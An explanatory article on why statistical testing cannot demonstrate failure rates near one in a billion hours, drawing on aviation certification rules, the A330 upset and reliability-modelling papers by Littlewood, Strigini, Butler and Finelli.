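# Why testing alone cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability

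## What does one catastrophic failure in a billion hours mean, and why is it demanded?

Ultra-high reliability, meaning a failure rate below about one in ten million hours of operation, is required of machines whose failure could kill many people. The best-known case is civil aviation, where regulators look for a rate of about one in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) for each way an airliner's own systems could cause a crash. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, and no manufacturer can run a flight computer for that long before it carries passengers. Two 1993 papers, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why no practical amount of testing can substitute for those years. Both papers are about software, where the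 danger comes from design mistakes rather than worn parts, but the argument applies to any system too complex for its makers to rule out such mistakes.

### A program that runs ten times a second

Suppose a simplified flight-control program reads the aircraft's sensors ten times a second, computes a position for the elevator (the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down) and sends the command. A failure is an event in which the program departs from its required behaviour, such as a command to dive in level flight. A fault is the defect that causes the failure, such as a wrong line of code or a situation the designers never considered. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives these as the standard meanings in dependable-systems engineering. A fault can lie in a program for decades without causing a failure, because it does nothing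 until particular inputs arrive.

That delay is why it makes sense to speak of a failure probability. A program is deterministic, so given the same inputs and the same internal state, it produces the same output every time, and it does not wear out. Considered alone, as Butler and Finelli put it, software is either correct or incorrect, and its "reliability" means nothing. In operation, however, gusts, sensor noise and pilots' actions feed the program an unpredictable sequence of inputs. A few of the possible inputs trigger a fault, so failures occur at random times.

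An accident over the Indian Ocean in October 2008 illustrates this mechanism. The flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 compared three units' readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When the readings differed significantly, the computers used the last valid value for 1.2 seconds, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. This method worked very well, except when one unit produced several false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. That happened on this flight, and the computers pitched the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. Australia's transport safety investigators, in ATSB's *In-flight upset*, found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340.

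Butler and Finelli turn this picture into a formula. Let p be the probability that one cycle of the program ends in failure, and K the number of cycles per hour. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt),

and the product Kp is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour. Ten cycles a second make 36,000 an hour, so a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows one failing cycle in about 36 trillion. The formula treats each cycle as a fresh draw with the same p, which is a simplification: sensor readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and some phases of flight are more dangerous than others. Relaxing it does not help the tester. If p changes during a flight, Butler and Finelli point out, the tester has to estimate it separately for each moment of interest.

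The value of p also depends on where the aircraft flies. A program's operational profile is how often different inputs and conditions occur in real use. The same code will meet its triggering inputs more or less often on short flights through rough mountain air than on calm ocean crossings. Littlewood and Strigini note that one operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A test therefore measures the failure rate only if the tester draws the inputs from the profile of the intended use. The tester also needs a test oracle, meaning whatever decides whether the outcome of a test was correct. For the elevator program, this might be a second, simpler calculation or an engineer reading the traces. If the oracle misses a wrong command, the tester counts the test as a success and the fault stays in the program.

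Failures per hour is a poor measure of reliability for some systems. The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor sits idle until something goes wrong elsewhere in the plant, and then it must work. Engineers describe such a system by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails on one randomly chosen occasion when it is needed.

### How "extremely improbable" became 10⁻⁹

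The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) current rule for large airplanes requires that each "catastrophic failure condition" be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one, but American law does not state the one-in-a-billion figure. The agency's guidance describes a failure condition as a state, caused by one or more failures or errors, that affects the airplane or the people in or near it. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) defines the condition as catastrophic if it would kill multiple people, usually with the loss of the airplane. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur even once in the combined service life of all airplanes of the type.

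The number appears in the accompanying guidance, the FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which equates "extremely improbable" with an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less. This average is the expected number of occurrences over the lives of all airplanes of the type, divided by their total flight hours. Less severe conditions may occur more often, up to about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for a "hazardous" condition, which might seriously injure or kill a few people, and about 10⁻⁵ for a "major" one. Judged by its injuries, the A330 upset resembles a hazardous condition. One event in 28 million hours is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is below the hazardous limit but about 36 times the catastrophic limit, although a rate based on a single event is only a rough estimate.

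British regulators worked out the figure in connection with Concorde, the supersonic airliner. By the account in the FAA circular, they began in the 1960s with a severe accident rate of about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that design hazards in aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents. A new design should do no worse, so all its catastrophic failure conditions together could have a rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that total meant adding up every hazard on the aircraft, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share:

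10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

European guidance repeats the derivation. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a page of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rulebook that also covers system safety, describes the figure of one hundred in the last step as "assumed, arbitrarily".

The FAA adopted the number in its first circular on the subject, *System Design Analysis* (1982). Aircraft were gaining more systems whose loss could cause a crash, and the agency wanted to keep that growth from raising the accident rate. The FAA has kept the values since then because it considers the safety achieved in service, with these numbers and the design rules around them, still acceptable.

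A rough accident rate, a rough share and an arbitrary count don't justify a precise threshold. The order of magnitude is better supported, because Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same figure by starting from the legal definition. A modern airliner type makes between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights in its operational life, at about 90 minutes each. A condition that should not happen in all that time must have a rate no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

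The FAA qualifies the 10⁻⁹ figure in several ways. A calculated value up to three times higher can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, because data on component failures are imprecise. Meeting the figure by calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. The figure is not a target for the accident rate, and it applies only to what the agency calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard.

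This last restriction matters most for software. Littlewood and Strigini noted when they quoted the aviation requirement that it excluded software faults. The FAA had already singled out errors in computer programs as a particular concern in 1982, but it addresses design errors through development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code, under standards such as DO-178C for software. Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements wherever engineers treat the rest of the risk numerically. They have a good case, because a passenger's risk is the same whether a relay sticks or a line of code is wrong, and the FAA circular itself lists errors as well as failures among the causes of a failure condition. If a program alone can cause a crash, 10⁻⁹ is the natural standard for it, even if nobody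 is required to calculate the value.

### What the rate means for a fleet

A rate that sounds absurdly strict for one aircraft looks ordinary for a fleet. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 9 × 10⁷ hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour the expected number of failures is 0.09, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.09), or about 9%. The same sum for other rates shows how little room there is:

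| Failure rate per hour | Expected failures in 9 × 10⁷ hours | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.9 | 59% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.09 | 9% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.009 | 0.9% |

Littlewood and Strigini did this arithmetic for a similar fleet, got about 0.1, and judged the requirement reasonable because an aircraft carries many critical systems. If an aircraft type really had the hundred catastrophic failure conditions assumed in the British allocation, and each sat exactly at its limit, the combined rate would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, and this fleet could expect nine crashes from its systems alone. The limit is tolerable only if most conditions stay well below it.

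### Targets outside aviation

Other industries have set requirements as strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite a safety-critical processor for urban trains with a limit of 10⁻¹² failures per hour, a thousand times stricter than the aviation number, and a key computer system in American air traffic control that could be out of service for only three seconds a year. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, adds two British nuclear examples. The required probability of failure on demand was 10⁻⁷ for the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor and 10⁻⁹ for that of the proposed UK EPR, a later reactor design. Littlewood and Strigini found it discouraging that the requirement had become a hundred times stricter without matching progress in ways to check it.

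| System | Target | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner, each catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ | per flight hour |
| Urban train processor | 10⁻¹² | per hour |
| US air traffic control computer | 10⁻⁷ | fraction of time out of service |
| Sizewell B protection system | 10⁻⁷ | per demand |
| Proposed UK EPR protection system | 10⁻⁹ | per demand |

The rows cannot be ranked directly because their units differ. Suppose a reactor needs its protection system once a year. A probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand then amounts to about 10⁻¹¹ dangerous failures per hour of plant operation, and 10⁻⁹ per demand to about 10⁻¹³. Sizewell B's requirement looks looser than the airliner's, but on this assumption it allows fewer dangerous failures per hour. The two also need different tests, because the airliner's requirement calls for hours of flight and the reactor's for a supply of realistic emergencies.

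How strict a target should be depends on how many people are exposed, how bad a failure is, and what the system replaces. Littlewood and Strigini remark that a surgical robot can reduce risk with only moderate reliability, because human surgery fails fairly often. Military aircraft may accept less safety against their own faults in exchange for technology that protects them from an enemy. But Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may insist that self-driving cars do a hundred or a thousand times better than human drivers. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 miles per hour, so that improvement would put self-driving cars at or beyond the standard for airliners. For AI systems whose failure might threaten human existence, Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively suggest 10⁻¹², though they call all such allocations speculative.

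### Achieving a rate and demonstrating it

Each of these targets is meaningful and may be achievable. A program with no faults has a failure rate of zero, and a careful team may well write one, at least if the program is small. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish setting a target and building a system that meets it from validation, which means gaining justified confidence that the system does meet it. The requirements they examined were often near or beyond the limits of what engineers could build, and more often beyond the limits of what engineers could validate. Butler and Finelli quote an earlier remark by Littlewood that even if a program did achieve such a low failure rate, which is unlikely, nobody could confirm it within a reasonable time.

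Two versions of the elevator program might differ only in that one has no faults and the other has a single fault, which realistic flying triggers on average once in ten million hours, crashing the aircraft each time. Suppose a manufacturer tests each version for 10,000 hours, more than a year of continuous operation, with inputs drawn from the true operational profile and an oracle that never errs. The fault-free version passes, and the faulty one has a 99.9% chance of passing too, in which case the two test records are identical. Over thirty years in the thousand aircraft above, the faulty version would cause about nine crashes and the fault-free version none.

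## How much failure-free testing would demonstrate that rate?

The 10,000-hour test could not distinguish between the two elevator programs because the faulty one was almost certain to pass. Passing is evidence of reliability only if the test is long enough that a program with an unacceptable failure rate would probably fail it. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the test would have to run for hundreds of thousands of years.

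### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of L per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−LT). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit chooses T so that a program exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing. Solving e^(−LT) = 0.05 gives LT = −ln 0.05, or about 3. In general, T hours without a failure support the claim

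L < −ln(1 − c) / T

at confidence c. The right-hand side is a confidence bound, meaning a limit on the failure rate that test results support at a stated level of confidence. It is about 3/T at 95% and 4.6/T at 99%.

Demonstrating a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence therefore takes 3 × 10⁹ hours of failure-free running, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years. Miller derived the bound before the two 1993 papers and calculated 525,000 years for 99% confidence, in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (1988), a report for the NASA centre where Butler and Finelli worked. Littlewood and Strigini cite Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan's *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (1990) for the matching bounds on the probability of failure on demand.

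| Claim | Failure-free test for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁷ per demand | 30 million demands | 46 million demands |
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 3.4 years | 5.3 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3,400 years | 5,300 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 342,000 years | 525,000 years |

By the same formula, the elevator program's 10,000 hours support a bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 300,000 times the target. The faulty version fails once in ten million hours, so a test with a 95% chance of exposing it would last 3,400 years. Even if the fleet of a thousand aircraft flew for all its thirty years without a failure, its 9 × 10⁷ hours would support a bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is still about 30 times the target, so the fleet's service record alone could not confirm, even by retirement, that the aircraft had met the standard.

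Confidence here describes the test rather than the program. A program worse than the limit would pass at most one time in twenty, but the share of passing programs that are good need not be 95%, because it also depends on how many of the programs tested are bad. Miller thought it sounded strange to be "99% confident" of one piece of software, and interpreted the figure as a property of the process that produces and tests it.

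A program that only just meets the requirement, with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, would probably fail the test, because it has a 5% chance of running for 3 × 10⁹ hours without failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, the manufacturer would have to build a program with a failure rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, nearly sixty times lower than required.

Allowing for a single failure makes the required test longer. The chance of at most one failure in T hours is e^(−LT)(1 + LT), which falls to 5% when LT is about 4.7. The test must therefore run for 4.7 × 10⁹ hours, or about 540,000 years, to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence. For the A330's single upset in 28 million hours, the 95% upper bound is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is nearly five times the simple estimate and above the limit for a hazardous condition.

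Littlewood and Wright explain in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that if a safety-critical program fails during testing, the developers must find and remove the fault. The test is therefore a specified run with no failures.

### Where the arithmetic is kind

For a system that acts only on demand, the same formula applies with demands in place of hours. If p is the probability of failure on demand, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). Demonstrating a p of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence needs about 30,000 failure-free demands, which takes three weeks at one simulated demand a minute. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives 46,000 demands for 99% confidence and notes that engineers ran such a test on the software of Sizewell B's primary protection system after the reactor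 was licensed. Demonstrating the 10⁻⁷ originally required of Sizewell B's protection as a whole would take 57 years at one demand a minute, even at 95% confidence.

Even a few hundred realistic tests can be very useful. A synchronisation fault delayed the first Space Shuttle launch, and *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) puts its probability of causing a failure at more than one in a hundred per mission. Three hundred realistic simulated missions would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing it. In the guidelines, which they wrote for suppliers to the European Space Agency, Littlewood and Strigini warn against giving up on statistical testing merely because it cannot support the strongest claims. They consider it the only way to gain high confidence that a system is not badly unreliable.

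### Waiting for failures

Butler and Finelli reached their conclusion through life testing, the traditional method for measuring the reliability of manufactured parts. The tester runs n copies under operating conditions, replaces each one that fails, and stops after r failures. If the mean time to failure is μ, the expected length of the test is μr/n.

Their example requires a probability of failure of 10⁻⁹ for an entire ten-hour mission. This amounts to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, so their figures are ten times stricter than a requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a program that exactly meets it, the expected wait for the first failure is:

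| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

At 10⁻⁹ per hour the last row would drop to about 11 years, which sounds almost practical. But Butler and Finelli point out that fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten. One failure is also poor evidence. In an appendix they consider a tester who must tell a system with a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours from one that is ten times worse, and who accepts a 5% risk of rejecting the good system. If the test stops at the first failure, the tester has a better than even chance of accepting the bad system. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1%, but 10,000 copies then need an expected 342 years. (The match with the 342 years above is a coincidence.)

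Running a thousand relays averages out the slight differences between them, but a thousand copies of a program all have exactly the same faults. The copies provide a thousand times the evidence of one copy only if each receives its own independently chosen inputs. If they all process the same simulated flight, the tester learns only what one copy would have shown.

### Even odds of lasting as long again

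Littlewood and Strigini ask something closer to what a passenger wants to know. If a program has run for T hours without failing, how likely is it to run for another t? They answer with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it on the test results to get a posterior. To represent an observer who knows nothing except the test record, they use a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. After T failure-free hours the posterior density for the rate L is T·e^(−LT). Averaging the chance of survival, e^(−Lt), over that posterior gives

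∫₀^∞ e^(−Lt) · T·e^(−LT) dL = T / (T + t).

When t equals T, the probability is one half. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has even odds of running for another thousand without failing, and even odds for a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing first. If the elevator program has run for 10,000 hours without failing, the chance that it fails during the next ten-hour flight is about one in a thousand. The chance that it gets through the fleet's 9 × 10⁷ hours without failing is about one in 9,000.

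The prior gives a rate between one and two failures per hour as much weight as a rate between zero and one, and few engineers would consider those ranges equally likely for a flight computer. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the prior is rather unrealistic. They adopted it because a more usual way of expressing ignorance gives probabilities that do not add up to one when the test produces no failures.

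Under the flat prior, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds x is e^(−xT), the same expression that produced the zero-failure bound, so the 95% limit is again 3/T. Littlewood and Strigini expect Bayesian and classical results to generally agree within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs, which would need other evidence to justify them. Changing how we represent ignorance therefore can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

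### What even this calculation assumes

The answer of hundreds of thousands of years is optimistic because it assumes that the test inputs represent real use, that the oracle is correct, that the tests are independent, and that the system and its failure rate stay the same throughout. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, drew up a longer list of conditions because many developers simply wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating records. Violating a condition usually weakens the claim, because most flaws in a test make it easier to pass.

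**Representative inputs.** Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case in which a company has logs of an operating system performing some function for 10⁸ hours without failure. That is more than three times the hours needed for 95% confidence in a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The hours count as evidence for a new use only if it has the same operational profile as the old one. A complete sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown hardly ever repeats, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone would show that the profiles match.

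They insist that the two profiles must be identical, not just similar. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier would leave that mode out of its records as irrelevant. If that combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail there, even though the two profiles differ at only one point. Software can also have hidden dependencies. One developer assured assessors that a program did not use GPS signals, but it stopped working as intended soon after they switched on a GPS jammer.

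A modest claim doesn't require the test profile to be identical to operational use. If the profile leaves out conditions that make up one demand in a million, the true failure probability can exceed the tested one by about one in a million at most. An error of that size hardly affects a claim of 10⁻³, but it undermines a claim of 10⁻⁶ or better, however long the test. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point in their guidelines, and add that new software may have no usage data from which to build a profile. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the tester has to correctly estimate the frequency of situations that arise once in a billion hours. The pattern of sensor spikes that upset the A330 appeared once in 28 million hours, and a careful tester could easily have left it out.

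**The oracle must be correct.** If it misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles from 3/T to 6/T. The problem is worse if the people who wrote the requirements and the people who built the test simulator share a misunderstanding, because the oracle then accepts the program's wrong behavior and no amount of further testing will reveal the fault. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap, fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now limit what a tester can claim.

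**Independent tests.** A thousand successes on near-identical sensor readings from one smooth flight are much weaker evidence than a thousand successes on different flights. In their guidelines, Littlewood and Strigini list several reasons why failures cluster: a failure can corrupt data that the program carries into the next run, an overloaded computer stays overloaded for a while, and inputs that change gradually can stay in a range where the program fails. They recommend choosing a longer unit of testing, such as a whole mission phase, so that one unit's outcome doesn't affect the next. Testers also need many such units, because if some missions are much harder than others and nobody knows which, a few very long runs may all happen to be easy.

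Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate how much this can matter. Their model has two parameters, the probability x that any given demand fails and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. The chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average and new runs begin a tenth as often, so the tester needs about ten times as many demands for the same bound. For a bound of 10⁻⁴, that means about 300,000 demands instead of 30,000. If λ is 1, the chance of passing is 1 − x however long the test is, so a system with a failure probability slightly above 10⁻⁴ has almost a 99.99% chance of passing.

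Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, and look for the lowest confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴ that is consistent with that suspicion. Surprisingly, as failure-free tests accumulate, this worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. This is because easy tests, or an oracle that misses failures, eventually become a better explanation for the spotless record than a reliable program. Their preliminary results suggest that the effect is much weaker if the assessor also thinks the program may have no faults at all. Even so, a tester can't make up for doubts about the tests by running more of them.

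**An unchanged system.** When developers fix a fault, they may introduce another, and Littlewood points out that nothing in the earlier record limits how bad the new one could be. The conservative policy is to treat the repaired program as a new program and start the count from zero, so if a failure occurred after three hundred thousand years of testing, none of those years would count. One could instead extrapolate from the pattern of earlier failures and repairs, but that depends on trusting the latest repair.

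The bound may also be too pessimistic, because a tester who deliberately picks inputs that seem likely to cause trouble may find more failures than real use would produce. Miller notes that removing this bias requires perfect knowledge of how often each input occurs in the field, which testers usually lack.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, make the more basic objection that techniques for predicting random hardware failures may not work for software. They report that many practising engineers are also suspicious of the idea. Littlewood had already given the standard reply, that unpredictable inputs make even a deterministic program's failures uncertain. This answers the objection that software is too deterministic for probability, but it doesn't establish that the conditions above hold for a particular program. If Daniels and Tudor are right,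 even the claim of 10⁻⁴ from 30,000 demands can't be relied on, and testing alone still can't demonstrate 10⁻⁹.

### No fixed limit

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any fixed limit on the reliability claims that testing can support. Readers often infer such a limit from this work, usually 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, and the pair complained that even sympathetic authors credited them with one. They wrote that it "would be absurd" to claim that the same limits apply to all systems, because software with safety implications ranges from nuclear protection programs that could in principle be a few lines long to the vast interconnected systems of air traffic control.

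They had meant to show how much failure-free operation is needed to support a given failure rate at a given confidence level, so that readers could judge whether that much testing was practical. A claimed rate must be stated with its confidence level, because the same test record supports many pairs of the two. The elevator program's 10,000 hours support a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour at 95% confidence, 7 × 10⁻⁵ at 50%, and 10⁻⁹ at 0.001%.

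## Can the testing be made faster or its results extrapolated?

Nobody can collect 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours if each hour of running gives only one hour of evidence. A tester could try to get more evidence from each hour by running the program faster than real time or by simulating mostly dangerous situations, or could stop early and extrapolate from the faults found so far. These methods work well for modest claims, but for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, they either leave the test far too long or depend on knowledge that the test doesn't supply.

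### Faster than real time

Butler and Finelli calculate how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure of a program that just meets its target. Let R be the time that one test takes, K the number of inputs per unit of time in real operation, and P the permitted probability of failure in a mission of length t. The mission contains Kt inputs, so each may fail with a probability of at most P/(Kt), and the tester needs Kt/P inputs on average to see one failure. The expected test time is therefore

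D ≈ R·K·t / P.

For a ten-hour mission with P = 10⁻⁹, and a test that always takes a tenth of a second, the result depends on how often the system acts:

| Inputs in real operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

The last rows are feasible because a system that acts once a day is mostly idle, and the tester can skip the idle time. The same is true of a reactor's protection system. If one simulated emergency took a tenth of a second instead of a minute, the 30 million demands needed for a claim of 10⁻⁷ would take five weeks instead of 57 years.

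A flight-control program has no such idle time. It needs ten or more inputs a second, and the tester can't change that. Butler and Finelli add that designers of real-time systems usually use the computer's full capacity, so a system with fewer inputs tends to spend longer on each. R is then proportional to 1/K, RK stays at one, and the expected test time returns to t/P, or 10¹⁰ hours. Checking whether each output is correct also often makes a test slower than real operation. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can quantify ultra-high reliability for a very slow system that they can test very quickly, but engineers don't usually class such systems as real-time.

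Computers have become much faster since 1993. A thousand emulators (programs that imitate the flight computer's hardware), each running 342 times faster than real time, would complete 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing in a year. Each emulator would run one cycle of the elevator program every 0.3 milliseconds. The main doubts would then be about the test equipment and the oracle, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011. For example, an emulator may not reveal faults that depend on the exact timing of the real hardware, like the synchronisation fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch.

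### Extrapolating from the faults found so far

Developers normally run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again, so failures should become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the record of failures to estimate the current failure rate and predict how it will change. Littlewood and Strigini consider these models the most mature way to assess software and report that their predictions are accurate in many cases. No single model works for every program, but an assessor can learn which to trust by comparing several models' earlier predictions with what the program then did.

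Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who recorded how six programs improved as faults were found and repaired. For the program called A1, the probability of failure per input at six successive stages was 0.98, 0.11, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and 0.00077. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these values:

ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415n,

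where n is the number of the fault. Each step along the line cuts the failure probability to about a quarter. At ten inputs a second, a probability of failure of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission requires p to be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line first drops below that value at the 24th fault, so the developers have to find and remove 23. The 23rd causes a failure once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it would take 340,000 years on average.

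Under the model, developers have to remove between 9 and 58 faults from each of the other five programs, and the last one takes between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find. These times are all very long, even though the number of faults varies widely, because the last fault still causes failures only somewhat more often than the target allows. A tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure at the target rate, and extrapolation shortens that wait by a factor of between 1.7 and 25.

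Even this saving depends on the line continuing. The data for A1 cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers eleven more. The two large early improvements also make the line steep. Over the last three steps, the failure probability fell by a factor of only 3.4 in total, and extrapolating from the last four points alone gives about 60 more faults to remove, rather than 17.

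Testing would still take too long even if it were sped up and its results extrapolated. Butler and Finelli consider a system with one input a minute, a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and tests that run a thousand times faster than real time. Finding the last fault in program A1 would take 42 years, and the times for the six programs range from 19 to 66 years.

Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in the test record of a command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure after each repair. Both times below are in the same units of execution time:

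| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. If that pattern continued, each tenfold increase in the mean time to failure would require about eighty times as much testing. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini report seeing the pattern consistently.

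Their explanation is that faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. The most active ones show up first, so each repair removes a less important fault than the one before, and the next takes longer to find. They cite data from Adams on some large systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If one such fault in a flight computer could cause a crash, its rate would be more than twenty times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and a fleet of a thousand aircraft would encounter it about twice in thirty years.

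Reliability growth models also tend to assume that every repair works, or to average the harmful repairs in with the rest, so they leave doubt about whether the latest repair worked.

### A worst case for the faults that remain

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, explain a bound that needs no fitted curve. Suppose a program contains a fault that causes failures at a rate of L per hour, and the developers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that the fault survives T hours of operation is e^(−LT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that is

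L·e^(−LT).

If L is large, the developers have almost certainly removed the fault by then. If L is small, the fault probably remains but does little harm. The worst case lies in between. The derivative with respect to L is (1 − LT)·e^(−LT), which is zero when L = 1/T, and the contribution is then 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can exceed this, whatever its actual rate. If the program started with N faults, their contributions add up to at most

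N / (eT).

If the elevator program started with ten faults and has run for 10,000 hours, the bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁹ takes 10⁹ × N/e hours for a program that started with N faults, which is about 42,000 years per fault, or 420,000 years for ten faults.

Unlike the zero-failure test, the bound applies however many failures occur during testing, so developers don't have to restart the test after each repair. But it is an average over possible outcomes, not a confidence bound. A fault with the worst-case rate has a 37% chance of surviving the test, and if it does, the program fails at a rate of 1/T, which is 2.7 times the bound for a single fault.

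Bishop and Bloomfield also assume that the operational profile stays the same, that the failure rates of different faults add up, and that each repair removes its fault without affecting the others. If a fault has to cause d failures before the developers can remove it, the bound rises to Nd/(eT).

Somebody also has to estimate N before testing starts, and an estimate ten times too low makes the bound ten times too low. For a small program, N can be less than one. If nine such programs in ten have no faults and the tenth has one, N is 0.1, and the time needed for 10⁻⁹ falls to 4,200 years. The chance that such a program runs for another T hours without failing is then at least 97.5%. Littlewood and Strigini calculated even odds for an observer who knows only the test record. The difference comes from the belief that the program probably has no faults, which needs its own evidence.

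In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic bound by also assuming that the failure rates of a program's faults follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Earlier research suggested that failure rates follow this pattern.

### Making rare situations common

Ordinary simulation wastes most of its time on uneventful situations. Importance sampling makes the dangerous ones more common and then corrects the result for the change.

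Suppose a car ahead brakes violently on one trip in a million, and an automated car behind it crashes on one in ten of those trips and never otherwise. The probability of a crash is 10⁻⁷ per trip, so ordinary simulation needs ten million trips on average to produce one crash. A tester who uses importance sampling makes the car ahead brake violently on half of the simulated trips. Out of 1,000 trips, about 500 then include violent braking and about 50 end in a crash. Violent braking is 500,000 times more common in the simulation than on the road, so each crash counts as 1/500,000 of a crash. The estimate is

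50 × (1/500,000) / 1,000 = 10⁻⁷ per trip.

This is the correct answer from only 1,000 trips. Ordinary simulation would need 500 million trips to produce 50 crashes.

More generally, if a situation x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the simulation, each failure in that situation gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimate is right on average as long as every situation in which the system could fail in reality can also occur in the simulation.

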